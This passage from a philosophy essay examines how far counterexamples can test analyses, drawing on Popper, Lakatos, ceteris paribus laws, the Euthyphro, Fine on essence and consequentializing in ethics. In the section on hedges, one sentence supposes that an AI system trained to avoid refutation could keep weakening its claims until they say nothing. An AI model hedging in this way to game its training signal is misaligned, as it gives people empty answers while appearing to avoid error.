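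The counterexamples also helped the models learn. The hardest formulas in the simpler of two notations had repetitions nested four deep. A model given only randomly chosen examples found the right formula for these in 3.2% of runs. Adding counterexamples raised this to 23.8%, and also having the model reflect on its mistakes and repair its proposals raised it to 38.1%. On the hardest formulas in the richer notation, the same two additions raised success from 38.9% to 68.5% and then to 74.1%. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, reached 85.7% on the hardest formulas in the simpler notation.

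These models received the counterexamples themselves, often as a pattern that stood for a whole family of strings. When Liu and colleagues supplied individual strings instead of patterns, the success rate on formulas with repetitions nested two deep fell from 85.7% to 47.6%. Telling the models only that an answer was wrong would presumably have helped much less.

The teacher's "none found" is different from a philosopher's because the teacher has the hidden formula to compare with the proposal. Liu and colleagues point out that a teacher without it could check proposals against test cases or known properties of the answer, but then a wrong proposal might pass. The teacher also relies on the theorem about short strings. Nobody has a similar theorem about knowledge, which would guarantee that any wrong analysis fails in some story less than a page long. If only 16 kinds of case could matter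 to whether something is a game, a philosopher could check all 16, but the philosopher would first have to know that there are only 16. (Even for regular expressions, "correct" means only that the proposal describes the same set of strings, which two quite different formulas can do.)

### Two conjectures about numbers

In mathematics, a conjecture can survive a long search for counterexamples and still be false, even when every case is checked correctly. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any whole number n greater than 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 (2 × 2 × 3) has three. The conjecture holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next number. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that a counterexample exists, without finding one, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest in 1980.

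The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros of a function closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. A zero anywhere else would be a counterexample. By 2021 computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found them all on the line, but mathematicians still considered the hypothesis unproved. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

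No one could have told from the numerical checks alone that one conjecture was true and the other false. Hundreds of millions of successful checks were a severe test only if a false conjecture would probably have failed within that range, and Pólya's conjecture, though false, did not. The number of cases that an analysis has passed is therefore a poor measure of how severely it has been tested.

### Ruling out the rivals

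Survival can also count as evidence when every rival has been refuted, but only if the list of rivals is complete. Mayo gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it overwhelmingly favors "90% of swans are white" over that claim. But it hardly tests whether the true figure is 90%, 30% or something else.

Bas van Fraassen made this into a famous objection in 1989. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any other they have thought of, but it might be the best of a *bad lot*, all of them false. His critics challenged him to show that the truth usually lies outside the theories considered. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen, reply that he doesn't have to, because anyone who infers that the best available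 theory is true needs a reason to think that the truth is among the available theories.

In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, a later version of the Bigfoot paper, Davey (2024) accepts the objection to the simple form of this inference and proposes a stricter form. He imagines waking up to a messy kitchen and blaming a roommate he is angry with, without considering that his other roommate could have done it. His explanation is the best he has considered because it is the only one he has considered. Davey thinks the inference is sound if we have good reason to believe that an explanation is the best of all those *easily available* to us, including ones we would think of with a bit more reflection or by asking an expert. He says people have such reason only fairly late in an inquiry, once they know a lot about the subject.

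That is a sensible standard, but even experts may not meet it in difficult subjects. In a 2006 book, the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit their evidence as well as the ones they accepted, and that later scientists adopted some of these *unconceived alternatives*. He concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position. The history of the analysis of knowledge looks similar. A careful philosopher who listed the available analyses in 1963 would have left out both the safety account and the one Goldman proposed in 1976. Asking every expert would not have helped, since none had thought of these accounts either.

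### Can failing to find a rival be evidence?

If experts have looked hard for a rival and found none, that may be a reason to think that few exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, express this idea as a theorem. They report that physicists strongly expected to observe the Higgs mechanism, which is connected with the masses of particles, at the Large Hadron Collider because nobody had found another theory that could account for the data.

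Scientists are more likely to find no rival to a theory if few rivals exist, so failing to find one is evidence that there are few. If few rivals fit the evidence, the theory scientists have found is more likely to keep fitting it. The theorem shows that, given some modest assumptions, including that the number of rivals might be finite, this failure must make the theory at least slightly more probable.

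Experts' failure to find a rival to a theory may support it only slightly, because they might also fail if the problem is too hard for them. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that no rivals exist and a 0.7 probability that many do. The theory has a 0.9 chance of being adequate if there are no rivals and a 0.2 chance if there are many, so its overall probability of being adequate is 0.41. Suppose too that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are many rivals, experts will miss all of them 25% of the time if the problem is easy and 95% of the time if it is hard. If the experts search and find nothing, the probability that the theory is adequate rises from 0.41 to 0.49, but the probability that the problem is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may support the claim that the problem is too complicated for current science more than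 it supports the theory.

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, objects to the second step. Scientists don't draw their theories at random like lottery tickets, so he sees no reason why a theory should become more probable just because it has fewer rivals. He also gives an example in which ruling out one of ten hypotheses makes some of the others less probable. The example seems to count the same evidence twice, since he updates first on the loss of the hypothesis and then on one of its consequences. His general objection is stronger, but the assumption he attacks seems reasonable whenever people often settle on a wrong hypothesis because several fit the evidence, as most of Wason's students did.

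It is harder to say how much support the argument gives. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid (2021) argues that the assumptions needed for significant support are plausible in a successful research field. He was replying to a critic who thought they had to be contrived. If theories in a field have often gone on to pass new tests, that suggests that good rivals are usually scarce there. Dawid and colleagues had earlier thought that philosophers could also use the argument in principle, but pointed out that philosophical theories have no record of empirical testing from which to estimate the strength of the support. For theories of knowledge, the closest equivalent is the record of proposed analyses, most of which failed.

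### What a severe search can support

Dawid and colleagues claim support only for a theory's *empirical adequacy*, meaning its agreement with all past and future observations, and they treat theories that make the same predictions as one theory. The closest equivalent for an analysis is sorting every case correctly, and surviving a search for counterexamples can support only that. The search might have a 95% chance of finding a counterexample to an analysis that gets some case wrong, but it has no chance of finding one to an analysis that gets every case right and is mistaken about what being an F consists in.

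Suppose that if the analysis with a 0.2 probability of sorting every case correctly does sort them all correctly, it has an even chance of also being right about what being an F consists in. The probability that it is right on both counts is then 0.1. If it survives the 95% search, the probability that it sorts every case correctly rises to 0.83, and the probability that it is right on both counts rises to 0.42. The second probability rises only because the first does. Even if an exhaustive search with perfect judges made the theorist certain that the analysis sorts every case correctly, the probability that it is right on both counts would be only 0.5.

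## Analyses that survive because they say little

A good search for counterexamples can find none because the analysis is right, or because it rules out so little that hardly any case could refute it. "A game is whatever is a game" would survive any search, but nobody would learn anything about games from its survival.

The *content* of a claim is how much it rules out. The earlier example used four features (rules, fun, more than one person, and skill), which gave 16 kinds of case and 65,536 possible definitions of a game. Judges can call each kind a game or not a game, so 32 verdicts are possible. Each claim in this table entails the ones below it.

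| Claim | Verdicts that would refute it | Definitions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Something is a game if and only if it has rules and people do it for fun | 16 | 1 |
| Every game has rules | 8 | 256 |
| Every game has rules or is something people do for fun | 4 | 4,096 |
| Every game is a game | 0 | 65,536 |

A verdict that refutes one of these claims also refutes every claim above it. In general, if one claim entails another, the stronger claim can't be true unless the weaker one is. Whatever refutes the weaker claim therefore refutes the stronger one too, so the weaker claim is never easier to refute. A theorist who cares only about avoiding refutation, or an AI system trained to avoid it, can keep weakening a claim until nothing in it can be refuted. A *hedge* is a qualification that lowers the risk of refutation by making a claim say less.

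### Popper's ranking of theories

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, ranks scientific theories by how much they forbid. He defines a theory's empirical content as the set of its *potential falsifiers*, the possible observation statements that contradict it. Theories can't be compared by counting their potential falsifiers, because every empirical theory has infinitely many. If a theory forbids an event, it also forbids that event happening together with any other. Popper therefore calls theory x more falsifiable than theory y if everything that would falsify y would also falsify x, but not the other way round. A tautology such as "every game is a game" has no potential falsifiers, so its falsifiability is 0. The falsifiability of a contradiction is 1, because every possible observation statement falsifies it. Empirical theories fall in between.

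His example is four claims about orbits. A circle is a kind of ellipse, so "all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles" entails both "all planets move in circles" and "all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses". Each of these entails "all planets move in ellipses", which has the least content of the four. The second and third claims can't be ranked against each other, because the second covers fewer bodies and the third allows more shapes.

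Popper's rule is to prefer the theories that scientists can test most severely, which are also the ones with the most content. Someone who only wanted to avoid refutation would prefer the theories with the least content. But a weaker claim is sometimes the right one. Planets don't move in circles, so astronomers were right to adopt the weaker claim that they move in ellipses, which still rules out nearly every other shape.

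### Conditions that depend on the verdict

Adding a condition to an analysis does not make it a weaker claim. Every complete definition in the game example conflicts with exactly 16 verdicts, however many conditions it has. Requiring skill as well as rules and fun makes the definition less likely to be too broad but more likely to be too narrow. Likewise, the proposal that knowledge is justified true belief that doesn't rest on a false step gets Gettier's case right but faces a new kind of counterexample. Suppose a waiter counts 31 guests when there are 30, and concludes that 40 chairs will be enough. He seems to know that 40 chairs will be enough, even though his conclusion rests on a falsehood.

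An analysis does lose content if nobody can tell whether a case meets its conditions until they have decided whether the case is an F. "Knowledge is what a knower has" is an obvious example, if a knower is just someone who has knowledge. "Knowledge is justified true belief that is not a Gettier case" sounds more respectable. But suppose that a Gettier case is any case in which a justified true belief falls short of knowledge. Then a justified true belief that is not a Gettier case is simply a justified true belief that is knowledge, and the analysis becomes:

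Someone knows that P if and only if they have a justified true belief that P and they know that P.

Knowledge could be analyzed as justified true belief that is not a Gettier case, where a Gettier case is any justified true belief that is not knowledge. This analysis is true as long as knowledge requires justified true belief. The extra clause removes the claim that Gettier refuted, that justified true belief is sufficient for knowledge, and leaves only the claim that it is necessary. A case of knowledge without belief would still refute the analysis, but no case could show that it is too broad. The clause would have more content if "Gettier case" meant a story built on Zagzebski's recipe of bad luck followed by good luck. People could then recognize a Gettier case by how the belief came to be true, and the analysis might turn out to be too broad.

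How informative the analysis "knowledge is justified true belief that isn't true by luck" is depends on which luck it excludes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a paradox here. Most people feel strongly that knowledge excludes luck, but some luck is always involved. A witness may know who robbed the bank only because she happened to look out of the window. If the condition excludes all luck, nobody knows anything, and if it excludes only the luck that prevents knowledge, it is uninformative. The safety account tries to avoid both results by excluding only luck that means the person could easily have been wrong.

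Theories of action have a similar difficulty. Many philosophers think that people act intentionally when their desires and beliefs cause what they do. Donald Davidson, who made this view influential, also gave a counterexample to its simple version. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally.

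Davidson's answer was that the desire and belief must cause the action "in the right way". Keil reports in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that Davidson thought trying to specify the right way was hopeless and even harmful, and Keil defends him. Without a specification, no story like the climber's can refute the theory. Whenever a desire and belief cause a movement that isn't intentional, the theory's defenders can answer that the movement wasn't caused in the right way. The theory then claims only that every intentional action is caused by a desire and belief. Some philosophers deny that, so the claim has content, but it is much less than an analysis of intentional action.

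### Redefining the terms

Another way to protect a claim is to change what its words mean. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is a dialogue between a teacher and a class about polyhedra, which are solids such as cubes and pyramids. The number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces seems always to be 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6. When other pupils produce counterexamples, a pupil called Delta replies each time that the object isn't really a polyhedron.

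| Counterexample | V − E + F | Delta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it | 4 | A polyhedron is a surface, so this is two polyhedra |
| Two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) joined only at an edge or a corner | 3 | Exactly two faces meet at each edge of a polyhedron, and its faces connect without going through a corner |
| A spiky "urchin" with 12 star-shaped faces | −6 | The sides of a polygon don't cross, so a star isn't a polygon and can't be a face |
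| A picture frame | 0 | Through any point in space, some plane cuts a polyhedron in a single polygon |

Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*. A pupil, Alpha, sarcastically suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would settle the dispute forever. Real mathematicians came close to this. In his footnotes, Lakatos quotes Ludwig Schläfli, who in 1852 denied that the urchin was a genuine polyhedron because it didn't satisfy the formula.

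Another pupil, Beta, admits that the counterexamples are polyhedra and restricts the claim instead, which Lakatos calls *exception-barring*. Beta first excludes polyhedra with cavities and tunnels, then also those with "multiple structure", like the joined tetrahedra. When the teacher objects that there may be more exceptions, Beta retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher calls this playing for safety. There might still be exceptions among the convex polyhedra, and Beta may have retreated too far, since many solids with dents also satisfy the formula. Beta is at least honest in giving up the cases that refuted the original claim, whereas Delta's redefinitions make that claim look as if it had never been in trouble.

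### Qualifications that leave something to refute

The philosopher Antony Flew thought that religious claims often lose their content in this way. In his parable, two explorers find a jungle clearing with many flowers and weeds, and one says that a gardener must look after it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but find nobody. Each time, the believer qualifies the claim, saying that the gardener is invisible, then that he has no smell, and so on. Eventually the other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications", and asked believers what would have to happen to disprove the love or existence of God. *Antony Flew on Religious Language* reports that he thought "God exists" no longer asserts anything if nothing could disprove it.

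But Flew didn't object to every qualification. In the passage printed in Philosophy Now's *Theology and Falsification*, he says that people can, and usually do, stop qualifying a claim before they have withdrawn it completely. For example, H. G. Wells's invisible man couldn't be seen, but he was otherwise like any other man, so bloodhounds could have found him.

An addition to a theory can even increase its content. Popper's example is Pauli's exclusion principle, under which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. Adding it to the older quantum theory made the theory more precise and so easier to test.

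Circular definitions can have content too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes an example from the philosopher of science Marc Lange. As a first attempt, he defines a law of nature as a truth that would still hold under any physically possible supposition. This is circular, because "physically possible" means consistent with the laws of nature, but it still rules out many lists of laws. Suppose someone's list contains the laws of physics and "all the fruit in my basket is red", but not the further truth that I bought the basket on a Tuesday. Now suppose that at least one of these two facts had been false. That is consistent with everything on the list, since I might have bought the basket on a Wednesday. For the list to pass, the fruit would still have to be red. But there is no reason to think it would be, because the fact about the fruit might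 just as well have been the false one, so the list fails.

Lange's later definition removes the circle by applying this test directly to sets of truths, without mentioning laws, but the circular version already contained the useful idea. Critics object that we need to know the laws to tell what would have happened if things had been different. Lange answers that facts about what would have happened are more basic than laws.

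### Other things being equal

The longest argument about hedges concerns generalizations that hold only "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). Some are easy to test. "Other things being equal, a driver with more alcohol in their blood is more likely to crash" compares drivers who differ only in how much they have drunk. Researchers could test it by putting people in a driving simulator and giving alcohol to a randomly chosen half.

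The law "Other things being equal, birds can fly" is harder to interpret. It means that birds can fly if nothing interferes. Without that qualification it is false, since some birds have broken wings. No finite list of exceptions could replace the qualification, because there is no limit to the things that can stop a bird from flying. But if "nothing interferes" excludes anything that stops a bird from flying, the law seems to mean only that birds can fly when nothing stops them from flying.

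Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey argued in 1995 that such laws aren't empty. They compared the qualification to a cheque, because someone who states the law promises that every exception has an explanation, supported by evidence other than the exception itself. If a bird can't fly, for example, an X-ray might show a broken wing. If an exception has no such explanation, the promise is broken and the law is worthless.

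Pietroski and Rey's conditions are too easy to meet. In *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (1999), Earman and Roberts argue that nobody has given an acceptable account of how ceteris paribus laws avoid triviality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one of their examples, "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". A wooden ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and there is plenty of independent evidence for that structure. The conditions therefore allow this silly law. Gerhard Schurz makes the same objection with "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo". When she doesn't see one, there is always some cause to point to. Schurz proved that the conditions require little more than that events have independently identifiable causes.

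Lange (2002) defends these laws differently in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* He gives the example that only aristocrats became officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had been especially gallant as a sailor, "or something like that". The list is open-ended, but readers can see that a commoner who married an admiral's daughter might well be an exception, and that being born on a Tuesday wouldn't make him one. Scientists learn in a similar way which disturbances matter in their field. An economist who says that a greater supply lowers prices doesn't have to mention that a comet might destroy the Earth.

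### A test for evasive qualifications

The navy example suggests that we can tell a good qualification from an evasion by checking whether someone who understands the qualification can apply it to a new case without first knowing the verdict. A vet can recognize an injured bird without asking whether it can fly. But the only reason to count being made of wood as interference is that wooden balls don't conduct electricity, so anyone applying that qualification has to know the verdict already.

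An analysis can pass the test without being precise. Deciding whether Smith is justified in his belief about the coins takes judgment, but people can do it without deciding whether he knows. The test is too strict for some circular accounts. Nobody could apply Lange's first definition to a single generalization without already knowing what the other laws are, but the definition still rules out whole lists of proposed laws.

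People also have to settle on the qualification before they see the case. Lange imagines someone who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and, after each failure, adds an exception: not on this track, not on sunny Tuesdays in March. Each version of the claim is easy to refute, but the runner never stands by any of them. Delta's redefinitions are similar. Each one passes the test on its own, which is why the next strange solid could refute the claim again, but nothing could refute someone who always had another redefinition ready.

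Alpha's joke definition fails the test. To find out whether a solid is a polyhedron in this sense, one has to calculate V − E + F, the number the original claim was supposed to predict. The teacher in the dialogue finds a better restriction in a proof of the formula. The proof imagines the polyhedron as made of thin rubber, removes one face and stretches the rest flat. A picture frame can't be flattened this way, so the teacher restricts the claim to "simple" polyhedra, those that can. Anyone can check whether a solid is simple without counting its corners, edges and faces.

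Because the condition passes the test, it is also open to counterexamples. Alpha puts a small cube on top of a larger one. The resulting solid is simple, as the condition requires, but it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The top of the large cube is now a ring around the small one, and a single line drawn from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two, as the proof assumed it would. The teacher therefore adds that any such line across a face must divide it. This excludes the ring, and it too can be applied without calculating V − E + F.

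These restrictions proved useful. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the solids that satisfy the formula form a class worth singling out: those that could be inflated into a sphere (provided that none of their faces is a ring). But a condition can pass the test and still have very little content. At one point a pupil notes that turning a certain false step of the proof into a condition would have left a theorem about only the tetrahedron.

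The same test shows what is wrong with "in the right way". Suppose an actor wants to look frightened and knows that trembling would do it. The thought of having to tremble in front of an audience makes him so nervous that he trembles. His desire and belief caused the trembling, but the phrase "in the right way" doesn't help us decide whether he trembled intentionally. We have to decide that first, and then say whether the trembling was caused in the right way.

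Other philosophers have tried to say more. Magill's *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy* looks at what immediately causes the movement, which in the climber's case is his awareness of what he is thinking of doing. Another proposal is that the agent must guide the movement as it happens and be able to correct it. The actor isn't guiding his trembling, so on this proposal he doesn't tremble intentionally, and we can work that out without first judging the case ourselves. The proposal could easily be wrong. Someone absorbed in a book may scratch an itch, moving their hand until it reaches the right spot, without noticing. If that movement is guided but not intentional, the proposal needs another condition.

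## Analyses that agree on every possible case but explain differently

An analysis can be substantive, survive every possible counterexample, and still not tell us what we wanted to know. The classic example is in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro consider the proposal that the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether those things are pious because the gods love them. He does not look for a counterexample, such as a pious act that some god dislikes.

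Euthyphro answers that the gods love pious things because they are pious. But Socrates points out that a thing is god-loved because the gods love it. If being pious and being god-loved were the same, the explanation would be circular, since the gods would love things because they are pious, and the things would be pious because the gods love them. Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to pious things, being loved by the gods, but has not said what piety is.

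Suppose that the gods never make mistakes about piety, and couldn't. Then the pious and the god-loved are *necessarily coextensive*, meaning that they include exactly the same things in every possible case. Any case that refuted one analysis of piety would refute the other:

- Necessarily, for all x, x is G if and only if x is H.
- So if something could be F without being G, it could be F without being H.
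- And if something could be G without being F, it could be H without being F.

No case can decide between two analyses that agree on every possible case, whereas a firm verdict on the right case would decide between the two accounts of knowledge that disagree about fake barns.

### Socrates and his set

If two analyses can agree on every possible case and still differ, then what a thing is must involve more than what is necessarily true of it. Fine (1992), in *Essence and Modality*, published in 1994, gave the best-known argument for this. He was attacking a popular account of *essence*, or what it is to be a particular thing. On that account, a property is essential to something if and only if the thing must have the property if it exists at all. Fine considers Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. His argument goes like this:

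1. Necessarily, if Socrates exists, so does the set whose only member is Socrates.
2. Necessarily, if Socrates and this set both exist, he belongs to it.
3. So, necessarily, if Socrates exists, he belongs to the set (from 1 and 2).
4. If the popular account is right, belonging to the set is therefore essential to Socrates.
5. But belonging to the set is no part of what Socrates is.
6. So the popular account is wrong (from 4 and 5).

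The first two premises are standard views about sets. The fifth matters most, and Fine supports it by remarking that nobody has ever thought you need to know which sets a person belongs to in order to understand what a person is. He also points out that having Socrates as a member does seem to be part of what the *set* is. But neither Socrates nor the set can exist without the other, so the facts about what is necessary don't reveal this asymmetry.

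The popular account also wrongly makes every necessary truth part of what Socrates is, even those that have nothing to do with him. For example, it is necessary that if he exists, there are infinitely many prime numbers, so the account counts this as part of his nature. As Fine remarks, anyone who discovered the nature of one thing would then have discovered the nature of everything.

Fine's case is an ordinary counterexample, meant to show that an analysis of essence is too broad. If it succeeds, it also shows a limit on what counterexamples to other analyses can do. Fine imagines two philosophers who agree on everything that is possible or necessary for people, minds and bodies. One thinks a mind and a body are abstractions from a person, and the other thinks a person and a mind are abstractions from a body. Neither could describe a possible case that the other would get wrong.

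Such ties are easy to produce. Fine gives the example "something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man and all triangles have three sides". Since triangles always have three sides, this fits every case that "unmarried man" fits. If an analysis fits every case, adding a necessary truth to it produces another that does too. Nobody would take the version with triangles seriously, but testing it against counterexamples would give the same result as testing the original.

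### Turning a ban into a ranking

In ethics, rival theories that people take seriously can agree on every possible case but explain the verdicts differently. *Act-consequentialism* holds that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Its critics describe acts that seem wrong despite having the best outcome, such as killing one innocent person to save several. Many of its defenders reply by changing the ranking of outcomes so that the theory implies these acts are wrong. To *consequentialize* a rival moral theory is to build a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts.

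The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case in which Abe could break a promise to prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking an equally important one. Most people think that Abe shouldn't break his promise. A consequentialist might try to match this verdict.

We can first treat everything that would be true if Abe acted as part of the outcome, including the fact that he broke a promise. A broken promise can then count as bad in itself, whatever its effects. But two broken promises are worse than one, so the theory implies that Abe should break his.

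Counting Abe's promise as three times as important as anyone else's would fix that. But Baumann points out in *Going Algorithmic* that this kind of adjustment gives the wrong answer when the positions are reversed. If Bert could get Abe to keep his promise by breaking his own, the theory would now require Bert to do so, which the ban on promise-breaking also forbids. To match the ban in both cases, each promise would have to count for more than the other.

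The usual solution is to give each person their own ranking.

| Ranking | Abe keeps his promise; Bert and Carl break theirs | Abe breaks his promise; Bert and Carl keep theirs |
|---|---|---|
| By number of broken promises | Worse | Better |
| Relative to Abe | Better | Worse |
| Relative to Bert | Worse | Better |

The theory tells each person to bring about the outcome that is best relative to them, so Abe keeps his promise, and so would Bert in Abe's position. If the ban is absolute, each person's ranking puts every outcome in which they break a promise now below every outcome in which they don't. If the ban also forbids Abe to break one promise today to avoid breaking two next week, the rankings have to be relative to times as well as people.

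There is also a general recipe, which ranks the outcomes of the acts that the original theory permits in each choice above the outcomes of those it forbids. Whenever such a ranking is possible, the two theories agree. But the recipe has the same fault as "caused in the right way". Nobody could use it to find out whether an act is wrong, because they would have to know that already to construct the ranking.

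Douglas Portmore, a leading defender of consequentializing, wants independent reasons for the ranking. He argues that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, so Abe ought to prefer keeping his own promise. Someone could reject this substantive claim about what Abe should prefer while agreeing that he shouldn't break his promise.

The same method works in the other direction. Portmore describes how a Kantian could reach the same verdicts as *utilitarianism*, the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible. Kantians hold that we must treat humanity as an end in itself and never merely as a means. They need only add that we do this if and only if we give everyone's interests equal weight in producing as much well-being as possible.

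### One theory or two?

James Dreier, who proposed the basic recipe in 1993, concludes that a moral theory and its consequentialist copy are the same theory in different notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two versions to giving the temperature of boiling water in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Dreier thinks only a theory's verdicts matter, because we have no idea of a good outcome independent of our idea of what to choose. He thinks two people who always recommend the same acts don't really disagree, even if one says that equality makes an outcome good and the other says only that it makes an act right.

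Portmore also holds that every remotely plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart, but he denies that the two are the same. He says a utilitarian, a Kantian and someone who bases morality on agreement could all accept the same list of permissible acts and still disagree about what makes those acts permissible. He prefers the consequentialist version because he finds its explanation more appealing. People often treat Dreier and Portmore as allies, but as Schroeder observes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, they can't both be right. If a theory and its counterpart were the same, one couldn't be more appealing than the other.

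Schroeder agrees with Portmore that there are two theories. He uses Robert Nozick's example of a theory on which we should maximize the happiness of all living things but never sacrifice a human being for others. Happiness comes in degrees, and under this theory we may trade one creature's happiness for another's. The ban on sacrificing people only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory has a reason to call only happiness "good", because the two parts work differently and rest on different facts about people and animals. Schroeder's point seems right, and it answers Dreier's challenge to say what goodness could be if not whatever we ought to choose.

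### What can't be copied

If every moral theory had a consequentialist copy, consequentialism would be compatible with any verdict about any act, and so would have no content. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that it does have some. To make copying as easy as possible, he ignores explanation and asks only about verdicts. He counts a theory as consequentialist if exactly one ranking of outcomes gives its verdicts, so that in every choice the right acts are those whose outcomes come highest. He proves that a theory passes if and only if it meets three conditions:

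- *Agent neutrality*: when two people choose among the same outcomes, the same ones are right for both.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always right.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice where x is available.

A theory that forbids all violations of rights breaks the second condition if people sometimes can't avoid violating someone's rights. Brown illustrates the third condition, which is less obvious, with a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative.

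| Choice | Well-being from each option | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: 100, B: 80, C: 120 | A and C |
| Second | A: 100, B: 80, D: 60 | A and B |

In the first choice, A is right and B is wrong, so A must rank above B. In the second, both are right, so they must rank equally, but no single ranking can place A both above B and equal to it.

Abe's duty to keep his promise violates the first condition, since Abe and Bert should choose differently between the same two outcomes. According to Brown, giving each person their own ranking doesn't help. Combining the rankings into one would require comparing an outcome considered relative to Abe with an outcome considered relative to Bert. Nobody ever has to choose between those, so many different combined rankings would give the same verdicts. Brown concludes that, under such a theory, each person should maximize something different,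 rather than everyone maximizing one thing, the good.

He thinks this is good news for consequentialism, because it makes the view substantive. He is confident that consequentialism is right to rule out dilemmas, but less sure that it is right about agent neutrality. Dreier also dismisses as implausible any theory that allows dilemmas. Martin Peterson would instead allow rankings that go in a circle, so that every option is worse than some other.

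Brown's result limits which theories we can call consequentialist, but it doesn't eliminate ties between theories that agree on every case. A ban on promise-breaking and a theory with a ranking for each person still agree about Abe, whatever we call the second theory. Some ties also involve theories that meet all three of Brown's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a religious version of utilitarianism, held by William Paley, on which an act is right because God wills it, and God, being perfectly good, wills whatever produces the most happiness. Ordinary utilitarianism gives the same verdicts without mentioning God. The two theories raise nearly the same question Socrates put to Euthyphro, but about what is right instead of what is pious.

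### What an explanation should add

Someone who only wants to sort cases needn't choose between analyses that agree on every possible case. Mathematicians, for example, are happy to have several definitions of computability that pick out the same functions. But people who ask "What is piety?" or "What is knowledge?" usually want more than a way to sort cases.

One thing philosophers want from an analysis is *priority*, an account of which facts hold because of which others. W. D. Ross thought that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break a promise. Portmore thinks it's wrong for Abe to break his promise because Abe ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. People can argue about this without disputing any verdict. Christopher Howard discusses a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He agrees that you shouldn't kill the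 sixth, but thinks the reason is that this person's value forbids using them as a mere means. He objects that the consequentialist has to appeal to your preference for keeping your own hands clean, which seems self-indulgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the victim's value could explain why you ought to have that preference, and the preference could then explain why killing is wrong. That reply removes the charge of self-indulgence, but leaves open why the explanation has to involve your preferences at all.

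People also want to know why an analysis's conditions belong together. Benjamin Sachs points out that a huge list of commands, one for each act, could match a consequentialist theory's verdicts. Shelly Kagan calls something similar a shopping list. The list would survive any counterexample that the original theory survives, but it wouldn't show what the forbidden acts have in common. Baumann suggests that a list becomes a theory only when someone adds a claim about what makes the acts on it right or wrong. Similarly, an analysis of knowledge that only listed every possible situation in which someone knows something wouldn't show what those situations have in common.

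Finally, an analysis should help explain why the concept matters to us. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates remarks that a person with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as a person who knows the way. So why do we value knowledge more? The safety account offers at least the start of an answer, since a belief that could not easily have been wrong is better to rely on. If we added "and all triangles have three sides" to that account, it would still fit the same cases, but the addition would do nothing to explain why anyone wants knowledge.

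Explanations also affect what people should conclude when they change their minds about something else. Suppose the religious utilitarian becomes convinced that God isn't good and wants us to torture children for fun. The religious theory would then imply that torturing them is right. An ordinary utilitarian who became convinced of the same thing about God would have no reason to change any moral view. If God is necessarily good, the two theories agree about every possible case. But people can be wrong about what is necessary, and the theories have different implications for what people should do if they are wrong.

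### Are the differences real?

Someone might suspect that these differences are only in how we describe things. Being 7 + 1 seems essential to the number 8, since we get to 8 by adding 1 to 7, but being 9 − 1 doesn't, since 9 comes later. Williamson argues in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions* that these judgments can't both be right. "7 + 1" and "9 − 1" stand for the same number, so if being 7 + 1 is essential to 8, being 9 − 1 is too.

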